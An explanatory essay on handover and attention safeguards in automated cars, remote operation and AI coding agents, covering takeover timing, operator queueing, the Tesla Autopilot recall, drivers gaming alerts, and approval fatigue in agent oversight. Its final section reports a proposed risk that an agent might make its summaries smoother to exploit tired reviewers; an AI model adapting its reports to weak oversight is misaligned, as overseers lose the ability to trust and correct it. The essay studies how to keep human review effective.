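Someone taking over needs to know what the system is doing now, why it is asking for help, how long they have and which decisions cannot wait. A car approaching a closed lane at 120 km/h could say, "Take over. Right lane closed in 400 metres. Car on your left." At an ordinary speaking pace, this takes about 5 of the 12 seconds before the car reaches the closure, so there is no time for a longer explanation. The car could show its speed and planned path on the windscreen, where the driver can check them without looking down.

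Knowing the reason for the request helps the driver decide what to look at first. If the message is "camera blocked", the driver knows to check the road for things the car may have missed. "Motorway ends" suggests that the car is still detecting traffic properly. If the system does not know the reason, it should report that. The message "airspeed readings disagree" would have helped the Air France crew more than alarms whose common cause they had to work out themselves.

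A handover can easily leave out pending decisions. If the car has started moving into the next lane, a driver who knows only that they must take over may straighten the wheel and cut across someone behind. A system that expects to hand over soon should avoid starting anything it cannot finish or safely cancel. When there is time, it can also warn the driver in advance. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early to get a feel for the process, and a car that knows its route can similarly give the driver a few minutes to prepare before the exit.

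Evidence that more informative requests help is still limited. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times on average. They point out that such requests might still improve what drivers do next, which their analysis did not measure.

Support should also fade gradually. A car could keep its lane assistance and automatic braking on while the driver begins to steer, then reduce the steering help over several seconds as the driver shows steady control. Based on Kuehn and colleagues' timings, some of that help should probably stay on for about 15 seconds after the request. But the driver and the car may each leave the steering to the other. Pilots deal with this by having one say aloud who has control and the other confirm it. A car could similarly keep control until the driver accepts it with a deliberate action, such as pressing a button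 on the wheel while looking at the road, and show clearly who is steering.

### How many remote operators are enough

Passing the task to a remote operator avoids relying on a driver who may be asleep, but the operator may already be helping another vehicle.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-car companies, found that remote staff generally answer questions or approve a plan while the car does the driving. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Advising a car is easier than driving it, because nobody has to take over a moving vehicle through a delayed video feed, but the advice can still be wrong. The report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information, although Waymo had told the senator that its cars can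 reject such advice.

The number of operators depends on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each answer takes:

average number of busy operators = requests per hour × hours per request

If 200 vehicles each send one 30-second request an hour, they create 6,000 seconds of work an hour, enough for 1.7 operators. Two operators could just about keep up, but requests arrive unevenly, so some vehicles would wait a long time. The table uses a standard queueing model, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that their lengths vary randomly around 30 seconds.

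| Operators on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 76% | 68 s |
| 3 | 56% | 30% | 7 s |
| 4 | 42% | 10% | 1 s |

Three operators are enough if a waiting vehicle can sit safely at the kerb, but not if a moving car needs an answer within 10 seconds, because about 19 percent of requests would still be in the queue by then. Senator Markey's report focuses on connection delay, which companies put at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds on average. That delay matters a great deal for remote steering, but for remote advice, the wait for a free operator can be far longer than the connection delay.

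Suppose something makes every vehicle request help ten times as often. Answering the resulting 2,000 requests an hour would take 17 operators. Three operators can answer only 360, so the backlog would grow by about 1,640 requests an hour.

A vehicle that has stopped to wait sends no new requests, which limits the backlog but leaves most of the fleet stationary. With three operators, the number of vehicles still driving would settle at about 36, because 36 vehicles send 360 requests an hour, which is as many as the operators can handle. The other 164 would be stationary, each waiting roughly 27 minutes. More than half of the fleet would have stopped within the first six minutes.

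Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could answer at most 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour. Whether that is comfortably more than needed depends on how often the vehicles send requests, which all seven companies declined to tell the senator.

### When the lights went out in San Francisco

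A surge of this kind happened on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of them, forcing drivers to swerve around the cars. Waymo suspended its service.

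In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the city-wide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. It also acknowledged a problem with its own safeguard, in a passage that CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reprinted. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage, but not how often they got stuck.

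Each request may have been reasonable on its own. A confirmation takes little time when one light is out and an operator is free, and a short stop does little harm on a quiet street. Across a city, however, the cars all needed help for the same reason, and each additional stopped car made stopping more harmful. A staffing plan that assumes requests are independent does not account for this.

Adding enough staff for a once-in-a-decade emergency would be expensive. When many cars send the same request, it would be cheaper to let a supervisor answer for a whole district, after checking that the answer is safe there. One wrong answer would then affect many cars, so each car should still check for traffic and pedestrians at every junction. The operator could also stop sending cars into the area once the queue passed a set length, and have waiting cars pull over before the junction.

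Clearing a jam also requires considering several cars together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another. An operator who takes requests strictly in order might spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front does.

### Who takes the blame

When a handover fails, people tend to blame whoever held the controls last. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

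Htin applies the idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at a phone, which Htin reports was streaming a television show.

The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving, and had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for a second in case of a false alarm. The company had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and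 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez, however, had accepted a duty to watch the road and was paid to do it. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it included the distraction in its finding of probable cause. Htin treats the streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement, but Mackworth's participants missed signals they were trying to find. Choosing to look at a phone is a different failure, and a person can fairly be held responsible for it.

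Blaming Vasquez, the driver, does not make Uber any less responsible. The NTSB listed the company's weak supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. Boredom is predictable in this job, and Uber was in a much better position than Vasquez to add a second operator or a working gaze monitor. Elish's criticism applies most clearly to the criminal case, in which only the person with the least control over the design faced punishment.

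Accepting a duty also means little if nobody could perform it. A driver who is legally reading in a Level 3 car and gets two seconds' notice of a crash breaks no promise by failing to prevent it. Htin argues that regulators who require a task people cannot reliably perform "are effectively mandating a breach of duty". He would hold a company negligent if it put a person in that role without designing the system around human abilities. Courts would then have to decide how much time and information a reasonable person needs, and takeover studies give them a starting point.

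They would also need to know what the person could see. For a car, that means recording the time and stated reason for each warning, and when the driver accepted control. For a remote operator, it means saving the video they saw and the number of vehicles in the queue. An operator who approved a bad manoeuvre after ten seconds with a clear picture bears more responsibility than one who had two seconds, a frozen image and 40 cars waiting.

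## How people learn to work around warnings and lockouts

Someone who drives with partial automation every day may see the same warning hundreds of times in a month. They soon learn how long it lasts and what makes it stop, so they may respond differently to the same series of escalating warnings in the fourth week than in the first. The IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed a group of new users and saw this happen.

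### A month with 14 new drivers

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people aged 25 to 58, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each had half an hour of instruction in a parked 2020 Tesla Model 3 and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Cameras filmed the driver, the centre screen and the road ahead. Together the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention alerts.

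Autopilot judged their engagement only by the force on the steering wheel. The cars had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor drivers. Its ladder had four stages:

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Action by the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
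| 3 | As in stage 2, flashing faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that automatic steering is off for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

The first stage could last about 15 seconds and the second about 10, although the car sometimes moved to the next stage sooner. Three times it went straight from the first stage to the fourth. Alerts that went past the first stage lasted 18 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 560 metres.

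The next table shows how the alerts changed from week to week. Rates are per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, and lockouts are a raw count.

| Week | Alerts that ended at stage 1 | Alerts that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers were getting a first-stage alert about every three miles. Mueller and colleagues examined what drivers did during these alerts and in the 10 seconds before and after them. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on phones, food and other things unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. After an alert ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had at the start of the study.

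The first-stage alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road or mirrors fell from 77 percent just before an alert to 56 percent during it, mostly because they turned to the centre screen, where the silent icon appeared.

Many of the alerts went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. This was true of 52 percent of the first-stage alerts in which the researchers could see the driver's hands, 67 percent of those that escalated, and eight of the nine lockouts they could check. The drivers' grip was probably too light for the sensor to register. They were touching the wheel as Tesla required, but that does not prove they were paying attention.

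The study is small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three others had the remaining four, and ten had none. The fall in lockouts therefore largely reflects one driver's behavior. All the drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and there was no comparison group with a different sequence of alerts and lockouts. The researchers could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts and in 11 of the lockouts. They also did not examine whole trips, so they could not determine how attentive drivers were between alerts.

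### What the drivers had learned

Mueller and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. Drivers may have learned how long they could look away or let go of the wheel before anything unpleasant happened, and used that time. More encouragingly, they may have learned to respond before the alerts escalated. If drivers can learn that much from escalating alerts in a month, they might learn better habits from a stricter sequence.

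Both readings fit, because drivers learned which behavior the car penalized. A first-stage alert had no penalty, but ignoring it led to noise and eventually the loss of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers therefore let more alerts start but let fewer continue.

Per 1,000 miles, drivers had 69 more first-stage alerts in the fourth week than in the first, and 2.7 fewer alerts that escalated. That is about 26 extra short alerts for each long one avoided. Assuming every alert marked a real lapse, the change would make driving safer only if a long lapse was more than 26 times as dangerous as a short one. A driver who ignores alerts for 18 seconds might well be in that much more danger, but the study did not measure crash risk. The ratio is also very uncertain because only nine alerts escalated in the fourth week.

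First-stage alerts were about 0.4 seconds shorter by the fourth week, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back in both the first week and the last. The alerts may have become shorter because drivers who already had a hand on the wheel had learned how much to turn it, not because drivers reacted faster.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation might leave drivers less time for other activities, though they say this needs testing. With shorter delays, attentive drivers would probably learn to tug at the wheel more often if the sensor cannot detect a resting hand. The researchers' other suggestion, which looks more promising, is that a car could take account of how many alerts a driver has had on the trip, how far those escalated and what the driver did afterwards. It could then shorten the delay for a driver who let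 go a second after every alert, without changing it for one who kept watching the road.

### When alarms become background noise

People can stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue and have measured it for longer than carmakers have. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

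Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if, in the previous two hours, they had received more alarms that needed no action. Some of those nurses may have been busier, but the pattern is consistent with people learning from experience that alarms seldom matter.

In their fourth week, the Autopilot drivers got an alert about every three minutes at 65 mph, more often than an audible alarm sounded at each bed in the San Francisco study. Yet they put a hand back on the wheel as promptly as they had in the first week. One likely reason is that a nurse can ignore a false alarm without consequence, while a driver who ignored Autopilot's alert soon heard a louder one. Escalating alerts can therefore keep people responding to alarms they no longer believe, but this is useful only if responding involves paying attention.

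### Doing just enough to satisfy the sensor

Drivers could satisfy Autopilot's alerts with very little attention and without looking up. They ended 66 percent of all alerts by moving the steering wheel, sometimes with a knee or another part of the body, and another 14 percent by turning a small scroll wheel on the steering wheel that normally adjusts settings such as the car's speed.

The same weakness appeared in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined in 2022. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as the car required, but still took no evasive action. Enforcing that requirement more strictly would not have helped them.

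Asking drivers to apply force to the wheel can also be dangerous. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but could continue to control the speed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering this way without realising it. In 43 cases, the crash happened less than 5 seconds after the steering switched off. NHTSA did not establish how many of these drivers were responding to an alert, but it is unwise to train drivers to tug at the wheel when a slightly harder tug turns off the steering.

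A better system requires a response that is hard to give without doing the job, such as looking at the road for two full seconds, although people can still fake this with more effort.

### Devices that pretend to be a driver

Some drivers use an object to respond for them. Decades ago, some Sydney train drivers wedged down a pedal with a flag stick. For cars, companies sell cheap accessories that imitate a hand on the wheel, and drivers have found ways to hide their eyes from the camera or show it something else. In 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of one steering-wheel device to stop selling it, but similar products are still on sale.

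In July 2026 another motorist filmed a woman who seemed to be asleep at the wheel of a Tesla Model Y travelling at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway. The motorist said two children were in the back, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Driver Appears To Nap At 62 MPH With Two Kids*. Carscoops thought the woman's sunglasses had probably fooled the camera but could not tell how she had satisfied the wheel sensor. If she was asleep, the safeguard failed when it was most needed, whether or not she meant to defeat it.

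Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transport secretary in September, citing 43 videos collected by NBC News in which people appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. Seventeen of them dated from 2026. The videos can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because there are millions of these cars and people share only the most striking footage, some of which may be staged. But they suggest that a lapse can last long enough for someone to notice it and start filming.

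A safeguard is harder to fool if it compares its sensors. If the wheel sensor detects a hand while the camera shows both of the driver's hands elsewhere, one of the readings is wrong. Changes in grip can also help distinguish a hand from an object, because a person's grip changes constantly and an object's pressure on the wheel may not. The most difficult case is a camera that cannot see the driver. If the car always falls back on the wheel sensor, a driver with a device on the wheel can fool it by blocking the camera. The driver can usually clear a blocked camera, so the car could display a request to do so and refuse to start the automation on the next trip until the camera is clear.

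### The recall of two million Teslas

In December 2023, Tesla recalled nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. This was the largest attempt so far to fix a safeguard against inattention after drivers had grown used to it.

The recall followed NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. NHTSA set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or the evidence was inconclusive. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

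NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined a weak check on drivers with few limits on where and how they could use the system. Other cars let drivers steer a little without switching off the assistance, but Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then shut off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in driving.

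Tesla agreed to the recall but said that it did not concur with the agency's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists what the software update changed:

- Autopilot monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- It was stricter when approaching traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways.
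- Attention messages became larger and moved higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.
- Drivers could choose a setting in which turning the wheel too hard switched off the speed control along with the steering.
- Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after the car had forced it off three or five times, depending on whether the cabin camera was available.

Because the fix was software, it reached most cars quickly. By the end of 2025, 98.8 percent of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only how many cars received the update.

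### Did the recall work?

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed its original investigation, NHTSA opened a second one, RQ24009, into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Nine were frontal collisions of the kind that had prompted the first investigation. The count alone cannot show whether the fix reduced the crash rate, which also depends on how far people drove on Autopilot before and after it.

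In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after Tesla's recall update. It also found that the setting meant to prevent confusion about who was steering was off by default in recalled cars, and that drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that began after a driver switched Autopilot on.

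Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The tests support his view that parts of the fix changed little, but they cannot show Tesla's motives. They also do not establish whether the week-long suspensions, the most novel part of the fix, worked.

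Tesla has the data to show whether drivers had fewer strikes after a suspension than before it, and whether they kept using Autopilot at all. NHTSA asked it for the number and dates of strikes and suspensions for each car, the number of hands-on-wheel warnings each week, and the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. But Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry by December 2026, nearly three years after the recall.

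### Relaxing the rule on phones

Tesla loosened one of its checks for Full Self-Driving. In November 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that Tesla would soon let drivers text, after looking at its safety statistics. A month later, when a driver asked whether the latest version allowed texting, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*).

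According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025), Tesla "allows" texting only in the sense that the car will not warn the driver or switch the system off, and the company accepts no liability for what happens. The driver's duty is unchanged, although the car now does less to enforce it, and texting at the wheel remains illegal in almost every US state.

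There is a reasonable case for varying warnings with the traffic, because the danger of a two-second glance depends on what is ahead, and drivers would be more likely to believe warnings if fewer were needless. But the car judges the traffic with the same sensors that the driver is supposed to be supervising, and Ford's car in San Antonio failed to detect the stationary Honda. A car that wrongly decides the road ahead is clear will relax the phone check when only the driver could prevent a crash.

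Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS study, raised a different objection, telling Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once a company encourages drivers to do other things, because people then use the system differently. If drivers learn whatever the car enforces, as her study suggests, they will learn to text in a car that allows it on a quiet road, and they may not stop when the traffic gets heavier.

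### Do lockouts deter people?

A lockout could work by making drivers more careful in future or by taking the automation away from people who misuse it. The evidence that lockouts make drivers more careful is encouraging but limited. In the IIHS study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, and the driver who had 12 became quicker to respond. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts are effective deterrents, but "possibly effective" would be safer, because one driver accounted for most of the lockouts and all the drivers were learning the car during the study. Mueller and colleagues also cite research in which owners found attention reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more.

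Drivers can learn from a penalty only if they know what it was for. After five of the 16 lockouts, the driver tried to turn Autopilot back on, in two cases within 2 seconds. These drivers may not have seen or understood the notice. Drivers would probably learn more from a plain message shown once the car has parked, such as "Autopilot turned off because you did not respond for 25 seconds", than from an icon that appears during an alarm.

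The second effect is more certain, because a person cannot misuse automation that will not start. But it takes the automation away from anyone the monitor misjudges as well. A small calculation shows how much this depends on the driver. Suppose that a car suspends anyone who collects a set number of strikes in 30 hours of driving, and that strikes arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson distribution). The rates are invented:

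| Driver | Average strikes in 30 hours | Chance of suspension at three strikes | Chance of suspension at five strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, and the monitor reads them well | 0.6 | 2% | 0.04% |
| Attentive, but the monitor reads them badly | 3 | 58% | 18% |
| Often on the phone | 10 | 99.7% | 97% |

Raising the limit from three strikes to five hardly helps the driver who is often on the phone. It almost eliminates mistaken suspensions for the first driver but does much less for the second, who gets five times as many false strikes. At the five-strike limit, the second driver is over 450 times as likely as the first to lose the automation. Strikes should therefore require stronger evidence than warnings do, and drivers should be able to see the reason for each strike and challenge it.

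The eight lockouts in which drivers had a hand on the wheel show that this is a practical concern. Those lockouts were not clearly mistaken, because the drivers had not given the response the car required. Some may have been looking at a phone with one hand on the wheel, and others may have believed they were already doing what the icon instructed.

### The tired driver

A lockout is most questionable when the driver is tired. A driver who was texting can put the phone away and drive well, but one who was nodding off is still drowsy and must now steer without the system that was keeping the car in its lane, perhaps for another hour. The IIHS study did not measure how people drove after a lockout, so it is unclear how often drowsy drivers keep going or whether this causes crashes. The UN's 30-minute lockout raises the same question.

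Leaving the automation on for a drowsy driver is not a good answer either. Lane-keeping may save a driver who dozes for 3 seconds, but it also removes the steering that might have helped them stay awake, and it relies on them to notice when it fails. Tesla nevertheless appears to favor it. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, cites a WIRED report that a software update added the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message invites drivers to use a system that needs constant supervision just after the car has found them less able to supervise it.

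A car could treat distraction and drowsiness differently. If the driver was distracted, the car could end the assistance as soon as they had taken over properly. If the driver was drowsy, it could keep lane-keeping and automatic braking on as a backup while it suggested places to stop, and apply the lockout only after the car had parked. The drowsy driver would lose the convenience of the automation but keep its protection on the way to a rest stop. Some people would ignore the advice and drive on, so the car would still need to be ready to stop by itself.

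## Applying the safeguard to AI agents that work on computers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages. Its overseer is usually the person who set the task. A common safeguard is the approval prompt, which blocks a risky action until that person approves it. This works much like a dead man's handle, because the action doesn't go ahead if the person doesn't respond.

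### How reviewing an agent differs from driving

It is normal to leave an AI agent working unattended. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user who started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes to look at in the morning. A driver who stops responding for ten seconds may need an ambulance, but a reviewer who stops responding for seven hours is probably asleep. The safeguard therefore needs to establish whether somebody has properly considered the next action that calls for human judgement, not whether the person is watching at every moment.

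Many of those actions can wait. A half-written report, for example, can usually be finished the next morning. An agent can therefore stop without much harm much more often than a car on a motorway can, so it can stop on weaker evidence that its overseer is not paying attention.

Some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests deciding how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it, for example to choose its own tools. It classes payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible. Designers can make some of these actions reversible, for example by requiring the agent to back up a file before deleting it, but a sent email can't be taken back.

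The hardest difference to deal with is that a reviewer can stop paying attention while still answering every prompt. A distracted driver usually looks away from the road, which a camera can detect. But when a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, the click looks the same as a considered decision.

### The evidence on approval fatigue

The best numbers on how often users approve an agent's actions come from the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

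A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users have stopped paying attention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, but only 3 percent of requests for single actions. This suggests that people read plans, although they may reject many of them because they wanted something slightly different, rather than because the plans were dangerous.

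Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half the users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Many people will turn off a safeguard that annoys them this much before it can protect them.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a second model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89 percent of the same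 commands.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so a developer guarding a real customer database would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be easy to spot. The decline over a session is less certain than the low average, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hastier all along.

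The coding-tool maker Cursor reached the same view but did not publish comparable figures. In its announcement *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak wrote that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Experienced users seem to change both how and how much they supervise. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's analysis, reports that experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent among new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in.

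That would be a better habit. An interruption is also better evidence than an approval that the overseer is paying attention, since it is hard to interrupt usefully without following what the agent is doing. The figures don't show whether any of the interruptions prevented serious harm.

### Reviewers who check and still miss the error

Overseers can stop paying attention in ways other than careless clicking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI and then ran a laboratory study with 36 programmers. Several interviewees described staying busy in a conversation with an AI without thinking about its content, and some realised this only after something went wrong.

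In the laboratory, each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic test in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the test in two. Although the researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions, participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

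In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but in only 40 of those did they examine a risk that mattered for the task. The checks produced a result that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other cases by different routes. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

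Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A beginner may be unable to judge the work even if a safeguard keeps them fully attentive.

These results suggest that the cameras cars use to monitor drivers' attention may not work well in the office. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing, but none of these signals reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the gap overstates how well time would predict a miss.

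Participants seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 cases involved six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If the finding holds up, a single correct task may be enough to undo the effect of a warning.

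### Signs of an inattentive reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that organisations should measure the quality of human review instead of assuming it is good. A designer could use four of the signals they describe to track a reviewer's engagement. The last column of the table compares each with the studies above.

| Signal | What suggests a lapse | Evidence so far |
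|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, or take no longer when the work is more complex | Shorter times went with missed defects in the programming study, but nobody there used time as a live alarm |
| Disagreement | The reviewer rejects less as the session goes on or the work gets harder | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
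| Questions | The reviewer does not ask for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal, and untested |
| Planted errors | The reviewer approves a mistake that somebody inserted on purpose | Researchers have used them to measure reviewers, but not in these studies to trigger a break |

Each signal can also appear when the overseer is paying attention. Reviews get faster when a person knows the project well, and disagreement falls when the agent improves. The number of questions seems an especially weak signal, because many of the programmers who missed defects had asked for checks that could not reveal them. A monitor would have to assess whether a question is relevant to the risk, which is much harder than counting questions.

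Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching the agent. If its summaries become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires, it may be adapting to weak review. They worry about this because developers may treat approvals as evidence of success when training or evaluating agents. A tired reviewer who approves whatever reads smoothly could therefore help produce an agent that writes more smoothly and explains less. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

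They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If a company requires at least 30 seconds per review, reviewers can leave the window open and look at something else. If it rewards them for disagreeing with the agent, they can reject harmless actions at random. A company could reduce both problems by showing the data to the reviewer first, using it to offer a break or a lighter workload, and keeping it out of pay and promotion decisions.

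### What planted errors can reveal

Planted errors test the thing that matters most, which is whether the reviewer catches mistakes. If a reviewer catches each one independently with the same probability, then:

chance of missing all the planted errors = (1 − catch rate)^(number planted)

A good reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors misses three in a row 0.1 percent of the time, while a poor one who catches 40 percent does so 22 percent of the time. If one reviewer in ten is poor and the rest are good, then by Bayes' rule a reviewer who has missed three in a row has a 96 percent chance of being poor.

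Most poor reviewers pass the same test, because 78 percent of them will catch at least one. The table shows how often other rules would flag each kind of reviewer.

| Rule for flagging a reviewer | Flags a reviewer who catches 90% | Flags a reviewer who catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses all 3 planted errors | 0.1% | 22% |
| Misses at least 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 65% |
| Misses at least 4 of 10 | 1.3% | 95% |

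Ten planted errors distinguish attentive reviewers from inattentive ones very well, but take time to collect. A reviewer who sees 100 prompts a day, one in 50 of them planted, needs a working week to see ten. Planted errors can identify someone whose reviewing has become a habit, but they are too slow to detect that a normally careful person is nodding off this afternoon. Planting many more would speed up detection, but it would also waste the reviewer's time and irritate them.

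The choice of planted errors matters as much as the number. A reviewer may learn to spot commands that delete everything and still miss a billing rule that ignores refunds. The planted error must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's vendor did this by changing only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

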